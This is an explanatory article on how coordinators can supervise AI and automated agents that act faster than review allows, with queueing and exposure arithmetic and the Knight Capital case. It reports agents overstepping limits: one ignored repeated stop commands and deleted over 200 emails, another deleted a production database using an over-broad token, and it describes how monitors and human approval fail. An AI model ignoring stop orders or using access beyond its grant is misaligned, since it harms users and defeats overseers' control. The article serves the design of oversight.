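# Supervising agents that act faster than their coordinator can review

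## What does it mean for agents to outrun their coordinator?

A coordinator is the person or model that assigns work to subordinate agents and remains responsible for the result. The agents may be robots, trading programs or AI models, and they usually carry out its instructions faster and more cheaply than it could. They outrun the coordinator when they act too soon or too often for it to check their actions, or in ways it can't understand well enough to check.

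Suppose a coordinator needs one minute to judge whether an action was right, and supervises 100 subordinates that each act every five seconds. Together they take 1,200 actions in the time the coordinator needs to judge one. Over an eight-hour day, the coordinator judges 480 actions and leaves 575,520 unreviewed. Checking them all would take 1,200 reviewers. If the subordinates were slowed to the coordinator's pace instead, each could act only once every 100 minutes, and all 100 together would do a twelfth of what one does at its normal speed.

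### Latency, throughput and comprehension

Talk of agents being "too fast to supervise" runs together three troubles that have different cures.

A latency gap occurs when the coordinator's check comes too late. This can happen with a single agent, which might take twelve more actions in the minute the coordinator spends judging one. Adding reviewers doesn't shorten the delay, because each still needs a minute to judge an action. The delay matters more when the action is hard to undo. The coordinator can correct a wrong line in a draft later, but may be unable to restore a deleted database.

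A throughput gap opens when there are too many actions to check, even if none of them is urgent. If the hundred subordinates only filed drafts, and no draft went out without approval, no wrong action would ever take effect, but the backlog would grow by 1,199 drafts a minute. In practice, the reviewer starts to hurry. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe users who approve one prompt after another until they stop paying close attention, a condition known as approval fatigue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the wider problem "oversight saturation" and notes that it grows with the number of agents and can set in long before any visible failure.

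Agents can also outrun a reviewer's comprehension, so that even a reviewer with enough time cannot follow what they did. In an example from *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, producing a 7,230-word log that takes about half an hour to read. Even a patient reader of such a log often cannot tell why an agent chose a tool or why the system changed its plan halfway.

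Reviewers also misjudge how much they have understood. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, participants ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Sometimes they misread the evidence they had. Their confidence hardly varied from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a good deal. The sample is small, but the result suggests that neither a reviewer's activity nor their confidence proves that the review worked. Having more agents to supervise makes this problem worse too. The talk *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents* raises the possibility that a supervisor could understand each agent individually and still not understand the organisation they form.

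Confusing the gaps leads people to choose the wrong remedy. Holding actions until someone has checked them addresses latency but creates a queue. Adding reviewers or checking only a sample eases the throughput problem. Neither approach makes an unintelligible log easier to read.

### Where it happens

A robot swarm is a group of fairly simple robots that each respond to their neighbours and surroundings by local rules, without a central program directing every move. The coordinator is a human operator, who typically gives commands to the group rather than to each robot. The operator's understanding tends to fail first. The operator may know exactly which rule each robot follows and still not foresee what a few hundred of them will do together, because the group's behaviour arises from their interactions. The robots are also physical, so nobody can undo a collision.

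In automated trading, programs decide on orders and send them to an exchange without human approval. The coordinators are the firm's traders and risk managers. A single order is easy to understand (a security, a price, a quantity), so the problem is mostly latency. A person takes roughly a fifth of a second to react to a light, while a fast trading program can respond to the market in well under a thousandth of a second, so it can act hundreds of times before a person reacts. The firm also cannot cancel a completed trade on its own, because the trade binds another party.

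The newest setting is systems of language models, in which an orchestrator splits a task among subagents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its Research feature this way, with a lead agent coordinating specialised subagents that work in parallel. The coordinator is itself a model, with a person somewhere above it. The software engineer Steve Yegge (2026), in *Fences, not Sandboxes*, describes running 50 to 60 agents to build a video game. Eighteen long-lived instances of Claude Fable 5, a strong and expensive model, serve as department heads and run fleets of other models that write, review and monitor. Only the Fable instances may talk to people. Yegge therefore depends on them for information about the other models, and either layer of models can act faster than the layer above it can review.

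All three gaps can open at once in such systems, and agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistake together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment in which agents shared a job queue of limited capacity. Having no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Checking even a small sample of the agents' actions would quickly reveal an error that widespread, but the damage also accumulates at the combined speed of all the agents making it.

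### Wiener's warning and Sheridan's supervisor

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this worry before any of these systems existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he disputed the view that a machine must stay under its maker's control because nothing comes out of it that the maker did not put in. His counterexample was a checkers program that learned from its games and could beat the man who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener granted that people might in principle eventually understand any machine they build, but he wrote that human criticism of a fast machine "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant", much as a driver may react to what he sees only after the car has hit the wall.

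Wiener also saw that an off switch is not enough, because a machine's owner may not know when to use it. A patient with locomotor ataxia similarly has sound muscles but falls over because he gets no feedback from them about where his limbs are. In another of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. This can happen at ordinary speeds if the bottles pile up faster than the news reaches the owner, so "fast" always means fast relative to a particular coordinator.

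Wiener advised that anyone who starts a machine too quick to interrupt had better be quite sure that the purpose put into it is the one they really want. This is sound but very demanding, since it requires an instruction with no mistakes. A coordinator who doubts that the instruction is perfect can also limit how much an agent can do under a wrong one. A rate limit caps how much may happen in a given time, and a delegation bound fixes in advance what an agent may do, spend or reach. He says little about such limits, or about throughput, perhaps because he was mostly thinking of one machine at a time.

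Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, approached the same relationship as a design problem. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, including semi-autonomous ones under human supervision. This kind of supervision is called supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it as one or more people setting the starting conditions for a computer, monitoring it, occasionally adjusting it and receiving information from it, while the computer closes the control loop. The computer closes the loop by sensing the state of the task, acting on it and sensing again, without a person in between. They compare the computer to a knowledgeable member of staff. Power plants and modern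 aircraft already worked this way by then, but Sheridan and Hennessy concede that designers were novices at it, and that industry and government were adopting the technology whether or not the science was ready.

Sheridan's short, undated essay *Automation* divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. A slow coordinator can plan and program properly before the run and learn from it afterward, but monitoring, diagnosis and intervention have to keep up with the machine. A supervisor who adjusts things "now and then" accepts that the machine will act unwatched in between, which is reasonable as long as little can go wrong in that time.

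### Before the action, after it, or by veto

Under review before action, an action waits until a reviewer allows it. The rule that makes it wait is an approval gate, and a reviewer who works one is "in the loop" in the strict sense. A supervisor "on the loop" has a right of veto instead, so actions go ahead unless the supervisor stops them. If nobody responds, work stops at an approval gate but continues under a veto. A veto also prevents harm only when the supervisor can notice an action and respond before it is complete. A trading program completes each order too quickly for that, so a human veto can at most cut short a run of orders.

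Later review means checking an action after it has taken effect. It cannot prevent the first loss, but it can lead to a repair and prevent a repetition. How much the reviewer finds depends on how far back they look. Passi and Singh watched a biology laboratory test an agent on data about the movement of fruit flies. The agent was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent all of them, and by luck the answer fell within the permitted error. The answer passed a check of the output alone, and the researchers found the fault only when they went through the steps.

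Ordinary usage is looser than these definitions. Mitchell and colleagues trace "human in the loop" to several origins. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the human supplies feedback for training. A vendor who promises a human in the loop may mean any of these.

The reviewer does not have to be human, and a team can use more than one kind of review. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which one lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as allowed and forbidden, checked every shell command and file edit before it ran. A separate offline monitor also reviewed the team's actions.

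### Why people accept the gap

In the same experiment, the thousand agents finished in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. An earlier effort, with dozens of agents and a researcher directing them, took 11 days. The comparison somewhat overstates the larger team's advantage, since it had a newer model and started with 47 lemmas already proved in the first effort, but a ninefold saving of time is still attractive. The later run also used about a third of the earlier one's six billion tokens, the word fragments in which a language model writes. That is still about 19,000 tokens a second, which is faster than anyone can read.

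Cost has the same effect. Yegge pays about $5,000 a month for his fleet because his subscriptions are discounted. At ordinary token prices he would pay around $122,000, which he admits no finance director would approve. Competition adds pressure, and Anthropic expects that some institutions will end up with only agents where agents are faster or cheaper. Garg (2026) argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax* that a subagent is valuable less for its speed than for what it keeps out of the orchestrator's context, the limited working memory in which everything competes for the model's attention. If he is right, part of the gap is deliberate, because the orchestrator delegates so that it doesn't have to see everything.

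Reviewing every action is a poor answer. *Looks Fine to Me* and Passi and Singh both observe that exhaustive review would throw away the benefit of delegating, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about oversight in general. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), approval requests that come too often or under time pressure can also make review worse, so a coordinator who insists on seeing everything may do more work and still catch fewer errors.

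### A test of real oversight

If nobody can check everything, a standard for oversight has to allow some unchecked actions but still rule out a reviewer who is there for show. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists four conditions: the reviewer has enough evidence to judge, enough time to weigh it, the authority to step in, and the ability to change what happens next. Without these, approval is largely a formality. Passi and Singh give a similar list of knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. They remark that a pause button does not help a user who cannot tell when to press it, which is the same problem as Wiener's ataxia.

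Neither list specifies how timely oversight must be. Oversight is real when the coordinator can learn of a problem, understand it and stop it before the loss passes a limit accepted in advance. The limit must be set beforehand because almost any loss can be described as worth risking after an accident. An alarm that nobody can interpret is not enough, nor is a correct diagnosis that arrives after the money is lost. Having a kill switch, which halts all of an agent's or a fleet's activity at once, is not enough by itself either. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that kill switches and rollbacks may not work on autonomous agents, and that a remedy may be impossible where actions are irreversible.

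The test requires a limit on acceptable loss and an honest estimate of how quickly the agents could reach it, but nobody has to look at each action. Suppose the coordinator of the hundred subordinates will tolerate fifty wrong actions, and a bad instruction reaches the whole fleet. The fiftieth wrong action comes two and a half seconds later. If the coordinator needs a minute to judge the first one, they have no real oversight of the fleet unless something faster than their own attention holds the actions back.

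## How much harm can be done before the coordinator can stop it?

A coordinator who has set a limit on acceptable loss still has to work out whether the agents could exceed it before anyone stops them. Stop latency is the time from the first wrong action until the wrong actions stop, and exposure is the harm the agents can do in that time. The coordinators in this section's cases are people, but the arithmetic is the same when the coordinator is a model.

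### The four parts of stop latency

A person or program has to notice that an action was wrong, diagnose the cause, decide to stop, and make the stop take effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives nearly the same sequence, but adds that the steps may overlap and that a stop need not wait for a full explanation. An automatic limit can act on a warning sign before anyone understands it.

A Google Cloud outage in June 2025 shows how response time can divide between detecting a fault, diagnosing it and stopping it. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* gives Google's timings. Engineers were working on the problem within two minutes, knew the cause within ten, had an off switch ready after about 25 and finished rolling it out within 40. Building the switch in advance might have saved 15 minutes, whereas a better alarm would have saved two at most.

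Errors take much longer to notice when the check comes after the work. IT Brief Australia reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of its end. An error in the first minute of a two-hour session could therefore go unnoticed for almost two and a half hours.

People can take a long time to decide to stop something, even when the problem is in plain view. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell at the foot of an escalator in Massachusetts, with his shirt tightening around his throat. People passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Trained staff can also let a problem continue. In June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents under test, and the on-call staff judged that the run could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI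 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI took the affected service offline a week later, after it had failed, as CyberScoop reported in *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The company has since promised to alert staff within 30 minutes and to pause the work automatically if a problem stays unresolved, so that the agents don't keep running because staff are undecided.

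An agent can keep doing harm after someone orders it to stop. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a director at Meta who watched an agent delete emails from her inbox and sent it repeated stop commands from her phone. The agent continued until she reached her computer and ended the process, by which time it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. Perez explains that such commands are weak because an instruction to stop is just one more input affecting what a language model does. Revoking the agent's credentials or cutting its connection works whatever the model writes, because these measures act on the ordinary software around it. Physical machines also need a minimum time to stop, which no rule can shorten, so railways limit a train's speed and require a minimum distance from the next train.

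Wang and colleagues studied 695 reported incidents. In 152, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In 60, the failure was visible but people had no real chance to step in, and 54 of those involved agents working with high autonomy. In 42, people tried to stop the system or take over and failed. An incident can fall into more than one group, and the press doesn't report a representative sample, so these counts don't estimate how often each failure happens. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents, and no stop occurred in about 80% of them. For agentic systems, the missing element was mostly a technical means of stopping them. A coordinator who assumes a stop latency of 30 minutes therefore also assumes that a working stop exists.

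### The exposure formula

If the agents make mistakes at a steady rate, exposure is a product of four factors:

**exposure = actions per unit of time × share that are harmful × harm per harmful action × stop latency**

If 200 agents each perform 10 actions a minute, together they perform 2,000 a minute, or 60,000 in the 30 minutes the coordinator needs to stop them. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, 60 of those actions are harmful. At $200 to put each one right, the total cost is $12,000.

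| Change | Actions before the stop | Harmful actions | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 60,000 | 60 | $12,000 |
| Half as many actions a minute | 30,000 | 30 | $6,000 |
| Half the harmful share (1 in 2,000) | 60,000 | 30 | $6,000 |
| Half the harm per harmful action ($100) | 60,000 | 60 | $6,000 |
| Half the stop latency (15 minutes) | 30,000 | 30 | $6,000 |
| All four halved | 15,000 | 7.5 | $750 |

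Halving any one of the four factors halves the total harm, but some are easier to reduce than others. Halving the agents' speed also halves their output, even when nothing is wrong. Shortening the stop latency doesn't reduce output while things go well, so it is the first thing to work on. A simple bound, such as a smaller spending limit, can often reduce the harm per action. The share of actions that are harmful is the hardest factor to control because it depends on mistakes the coordinator has not foreseen. A coordinator who has already decided how much harm is acceptable can also solve the formula for a rate limit.

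Stop latency is the sum of several delays, so halving the longest one saves the most time. Suppose the 30 minutes consist of 20 for noticing, six for diagnosing, three for deciding and one for the stop to take effect. Halving the time for noticing reduces the harmful actions from 60 to 40, while halving the time for the stop to take effect reduces them only to 59.

Reducing one factor can also increase another. Suppose the coordinator notices errors by checking one action in 100 at random. On average, the agents will take 100 harmful actions before the coordinator finds one, however common or rare such actions are. In the example, noticing alone takes 50 minutes. If the agents become twice as reliable, harm accumulates half as fast, but the coordinator takes 100 minutes to notice, so the harm done by then is the same.

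### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The average share of harmful actions doesn't show whether agents fail separately or together. If the share is one in 1,000, each agent might slip now and then, or all 200 agents might get everything wrong in one half-hour out of 1,000. Both fleets average 60 harmful actions per half-hour, but the second takes all 60,000 of its harmful actions in a single half-hour. Google's outage was of this second kind. According to the company's incident report, which Ventrata reproduced on its status page, a policy entry with blank fields spread to every region within seconds, and the same program crashed in all of them. For agents that share a model, an instruction or a configuration file, the coordinator's formula should use the share of actions that would be harmful during a fault, which may be close to all of them.

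The formula also fails when harm compounds. If the first five minutes cost $1,000 and each later five minutes cost twice as much as the five before, the total loss is $7,000 after 15 minutes and $63,000 after 30, so halving the stop latency from 30 minutes cuts the loss to a ninth. Harm can also continue after the agents have stopped. Wang and colleagues describe how Lovable's coding agent wrote a login check backwards, so that it let in the people it should have kept out. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and stopping the agent would not have repaired any of them.

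The formula is least useful for a single irreversible act. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The founder said it took one call to the cloud provider's system, as Computing reported in *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. If such a call is one action in a million, an agent taking ten actions a minute has an expected 0.0003 of them in half an hour. That number is small, but one call is enough to delete the whole database, and a faster stop doesn't help because there is no second harmful action to prevent. Denying the agent the power to delete the database would have helped. Wang and colleagues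 note that the agent used an access token issued for managing web domains, which also allowed it to destroy production data.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The best-documented case of a system acting too fast for its owners to control happened at Knight Capital, an American broker whose trading made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The system was an order router called SMARS, which used no AI. It split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong. This US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order settled the agency's case against Knight under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of trading directly on exchanges. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

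Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the router. A counter tracked the shares traded for each parent order and stopped Power Peg's child orders once the parent was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After that, if anyone had switched Power Peg on, it would have kept sending child orders after the parent was filled, with nothing to stop it.

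In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new retail order programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated the old function. Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, beginning on 27 July, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second check.

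The programme opened on 1 August. At about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems began sending staff automated emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". They sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them as they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded when customers' orders had been filled, but this information never reached the router, which kept sending child orders. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million executions, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks.

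Knight's technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse, because incoming orders that carried the flag now activated Power Peg on those servers too.

By the end, Knight had an unwanted net holding of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks. In another 74 it was net short by about $3.15 billion, having sold shares it did not own and would have to buy. Its final loss from getting out of these positions was $461.1 million, according to Wagner (2012), *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, and it took a further charge of $143 million for damage to its brand and competitive position. Very little of the trading could be reversed. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in six of some 148 stocks that early reports counted as affected, according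 to IEEE Spectrum's *"Technology Issue" Roils Stock Market*.

Over 45 minutes, this comes to about 1,500 executions a second and a loss of $10 million a minute. Each customer order led to nearly 19,000 executions. A typical execution involved about 100 shares and cost Knight around $115, so a reviewer who looked at any one of them would probably have seen nothing alarming. In the formula's terms, the harm per action was tiny, and the loss was large because of the rate of executions, a fault that made almost every order unwanted, and the 45 minutes it lasted.

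The averages don't show how the losses changed over the morning, though. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced) compared trading on the New York Stock Exchange with the previous week's average. Volume was 12% above that average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third, and it peaked at 9:58, when it was six times higher. Knight therefore probably lost less than $10 million in each of the first minutes. Its own orders also moved the market. In 37 stocks, they made up more than half the trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so later executions in a stock may well have cost more than earlier ones.

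### Where the 45 minutes went

Knight noticed the problem within a few minutes. Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening in an internal account that temporarily held unmatched trades, and the exchange's chief executive said the exchange had contacted Knight "within minutes". Better monitoring could have made this faster. Knight's main risk monitor raised no automatic alarms, lagged when trading was heavy, and didn't show each account's limits, so the person watching had to know them by heart. A program that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a control the SEC found missing, could have raised an alarm within seconds. If Knight had treated the emails as alerts, staff would have had up to 89 minutes to fix the fault before the first bad trade, and the stop latency might have been zero.

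Diagnosis seems to have taken most of the remaining time. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The 97 emails named both the router and the obsolete function, but nobody used them for diagnosis after the market opened either. Feeding them into Knight's monitoring would have shortened diagnosis too.

The time Knight's staff spent deciding is hard to separate from the time they spent diagnosing, because Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. They kept it connected while they looked for the fault. A written rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have removed diagnosis from the stop latency. If Knight had disconnected the system five minutes after the opening, it would have lost about $50 million at the average rate, and probably less because losses built up more slowly at the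 start.

The failed repair belongs to the last part, making the stop take effect. The SEC does not say when the repair happened, but trading volume did not fall back to near its recent average until 10:15. A tested kill switch on the router would have shortened this part. Traders told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that firms like Knight usually have one, and some were baffled that nobody had used it. Knight already had automatic shutdowns that stopped certain strategies of one trading group when losses passed a limit, but it had nothing comparable for the router.

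A limit on the firm's total position that automatically stopped the router from sending orders would have shortened all four parts, because no one would have had to notice, diagnose or decide anything. The account where the trades piled up had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to any control that could block orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected limit would have stopped the router almost immediately. A limit that low might also have halted legitimate trading on an ordinary busy day, but even a $100 million limit would have been reached after about 40 seconds at the average rate.

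The engineering blog Kitchen Soap (2013) objected to reading the Knight case in hindsight, quoting the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's argument that what people should have done, judged by facts known only later, does not explain what they did. That is a fair objection to blaming the technician who missed a server, and it applies to some remedies more than others. A second check of the servers would have caught the fault, but one has to know about the fault to see why that check mattered so much, whereas a position limit also protects against faults nobody has thought of. Knight already had a reason to want such a limit, because in October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used leftover test data to generate live quotes. It tightened the controls on that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not broadly examine whether its other systems could send erroneous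 orders.

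## How many actions can one reviewer check?

The exposure formula takes stop latency as given, as if the coordinator started checking the moment something went wrong. The reviewer in this section is a person, who can't do that while busy with other requests. A wrong action may wait in a queue before anyone examines it, and if it has already taken effect, the wait adds to the time needed to notice the error.

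### The reviewer as a queue

Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes per request on average, and so can review 30 requests an hour. Requests arrive at random, and the reviewer takes them in order. Most reviews are short and a few run long. In the simplest queue of this kind, the mean time in hours from a request's arrival to its decision is one divided by the difference between hourly capacity and hourly arrivals. At 27 requests an hour, the difference is three, so the mean time is 20 minutes. At 29 requests an hour, the mean time is an hour.

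| Requests an hour | Reviewer busy | Mean time to a decision | Requests waiting or under review |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | 1 |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 4 |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 9 |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes | 29 |
| 600 | 100% | grows without limit | grows by 570 an hour |

If a reviewer can check 30 requests an hour, an increase from 27 to 29 triples the delay because it uses up two thirds of the reviewer's spare time. Requests that arrive at random sometimes come in clumps, and the reviewer needs spare time to clear them. If ten extra requests arrive at once, a reviewer who normally gets 15 an hour clears them in about 40 minutes. At 27 an hour this takes over three hours, and at 29 it takes ten. Quiet spells don't make up for it, since the reviewer can't check requests before they arrive. A coordinator who wants decisions within ten minutes on average should therefore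 plan for 24 requests an hour, not 30. A person who supervises several robots faces a similar queue when two of them need help at once.

At 600 requests an hour, the queue keeps growing because the reviewer can check only 30 an hour. A request that arrives after the first hour has 570 others ahead of it and waits 19 hours. Coverage, the share of requests that the reviewer checks, is 5%. Twenty reviewers would have no slack, so the coordinator would need at least 21.

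An approval gate can prevent such a backlog if every agent stops until it gets an answer. Suppose the 600 requests come from 20 agents that could each act every two minutes. At most 20 requests can then be waiting, but each agent acts only about once every 40 minutes. The agents spend most of their time waiting, which is why people are tempted to switch the gate off.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the general constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the reviewer's time per item, and C is the reviewer time available. When V × L exceeds C, some items go unchecked or each gets a shorter look. A reviewer who checks all 600 requests has six seconds for each. Naito also shows that adding reviewers helps less than one might hope if the load compounds. At 30% growth a year, doubling capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years.

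### Why uneven reviews make it worse

The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the mean wait for any mix of short and long reviews, as long as requests arrive independently of one another:

**W = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × s**

Here W is the mean wait before a review begins, and s is the mean length of a review. The share of time the reviewer is busy, ρ, equals the number of requests per unit of time multiplied by s. The symbol c² measures how much review lengths vary. It is their variance divided by s², so it is zero if all reviews take equally long and one in the simple queue above.

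At 27 requests an hour, ρ is 0.9 and the first factor is 9. With c² equal to 1, the mean wait is 18 minutes, and the two-minute review brings the total to 20. If every review took exactly two minutes, the wait would fall to nine minutes. If 95% of reviews took one minute and 5% took 21, the mean length would still be two minutes, but c² would be 4.75 and the wait would rise to 52 minutes. The long reviews would fill more than half of the reviewer's working time, so a request that arrived while the reviewer was busy would probably have to wait for one of them to finish.

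Agents' work seems to be uneven in how much review it needs. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) tended either to go through at once or to drag on through failed revisions. Studies of human pull requests report a more gradual spread.

Requests from agents may also not arrive independently, because subagents that start together often finish together. An approximation for such bursts replaces the 1 in the formula with a measure of how uneven the gaps between arrivals are, calculated the same way as c². If that measure is 4, the 18-minute wait becomes 45 minutes, even with the same number of requests and the same review lengths.

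### When faster drafts lengthen the queue

So far a request has needed one review and then disappeared. In practice some approved work comes back because it was wrong. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, add this to the queue. In their model, a team receives tasks at random and either does each one by hand or reviews a draft written by an AI. A task done by hand takes H hours of human attention on average. A draft takes r hours to review, and with probability p an error survives the review and later costs the team m hours of repair on average. The mean attention an AI-assisted task takes is therefore

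**A = r + p × m**

A longer review lowers p, but reviewers find fewer errors with each extra minute, and they may miss some errors however long they spend. The formula leaves out the time the AI needs to write the draft because it makes almost no difference to the team either way.

AI-assisted tasks wait less than manual ones only if

**u_A / u_H < (H / A)² × (1 − ρ_A) / (1 − ρ_H)**

where u is 1 + c² for each way of working and ρ is again the share of time the team is busy. The left side shows how much more uneven the AI-assisted work is. The right side shows how much unevenness the saving in time can pay for, and it grows as the manual team approaches full load.

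In Bartolucci and Vivo's illustration, a manual task takes one hour with little variation. Reviewing a draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts come back and take about another two hours and 20 minutes each, so the mean is 51 minutes. Switching to review shortens the average task, but tasks wait longer unless the manual team would be busy more than 76% of the time. With one task arriving every two hours, switching raises the mean wait from 33 minutes to 42. With nine tasks every ten hours, it cuts the mean wait from about five hours to about three.

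An AI-assisted task takes nine minutes less once someone starts on it, which roughly offsets the penalty in the first case and leaves the total time at about 93 minutes either way. The team's small gain in capacity matters more for a coordinator. The team can complete one task an hour by hand and about 1.18 with AI, however fast the drafts come. The model holds the number of tasks fixed, but people who get faster agents usually give them more to do. If the agents bring in over 18% more tasks than the team could handle by hand, the queue grows without limit.

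Bartolucci and Vivo also ask how closely a busy reviewer should look. Suppose a glance at a draft suggests a probability π that it contains an error, and an error that escapes costs K. Review removes the remaining risk at a rate κ, which reflects the reviewer's skill, so the first moments of checking are worth κ × K × π per unit of time. They also cost θ per unit of time, because everything else in the queue has to wait. Checking is worthwhile only if π is greater than

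**θ / (κ × K)**

As the queue lengthens, θ rises, and so does the threshold. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common, which lengthens the queue and raises the threshold from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer would then pass a draft with a 30% chance of error without reading it, although they would have checked it before. They do this to minimise total cost, not out of laziness or bias, but it means they do the least checking per draft when the drafts are worst.

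The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on K. If a coordinator sets K high enough for an irreversible action, the action will be checked however long the queue is. But a reviewer whose manager complains about delays, and who never hears about the errors, may act as if K were small. There is evidence that people check less when time is short. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

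### What happens to attention

Reviewers may also stop looking carefully without calculating anything. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as they saw more. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

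A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless and users should approve them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they don't approve everything out of habit, but a plan leaves more room for disagreement than a command.

Anthropic therefore tested attention directly by hiring 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published this to support its switch to an automated checker, which it sells as part of the product. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, and those who got through 50 requests may have clicked through requests faster from the start. Real users may well do better, but they could do much better than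 even the early 17% and still miss most dangerous commands.

Many users tell agents to stop asking for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the user couldn't tell from the request what would happen. For example, a user who approves a command that runs a setup script also approves whatever the script contains.

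As users gain experience, they move from approving an agent's actions in advance to letting it act and interrupting when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 did so in over 40%. Newer users interrupted it in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, although not every interruption catches a mistake. In 17% of interruptions, people stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also expects this kind of supervision to work much less well when one person supervises several agents.

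Medicine has longer records of people responding to warnings. Doctors override most of the alerts that prescribing software gives them about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study of two large medical centres where the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Many alerts are irrelevant and doctors are right to override them, so these rates don't show how often doctors missed a real danger.

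Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for the causes of the overrides in more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care sent to 112 clinicians. With each additional reminder per patient visit, a clinician became 30% less likely to accept any of them. Repeating reminders for the same patient also lowered acceptance. But clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders, and new reminders did not lose their effect over the following months.

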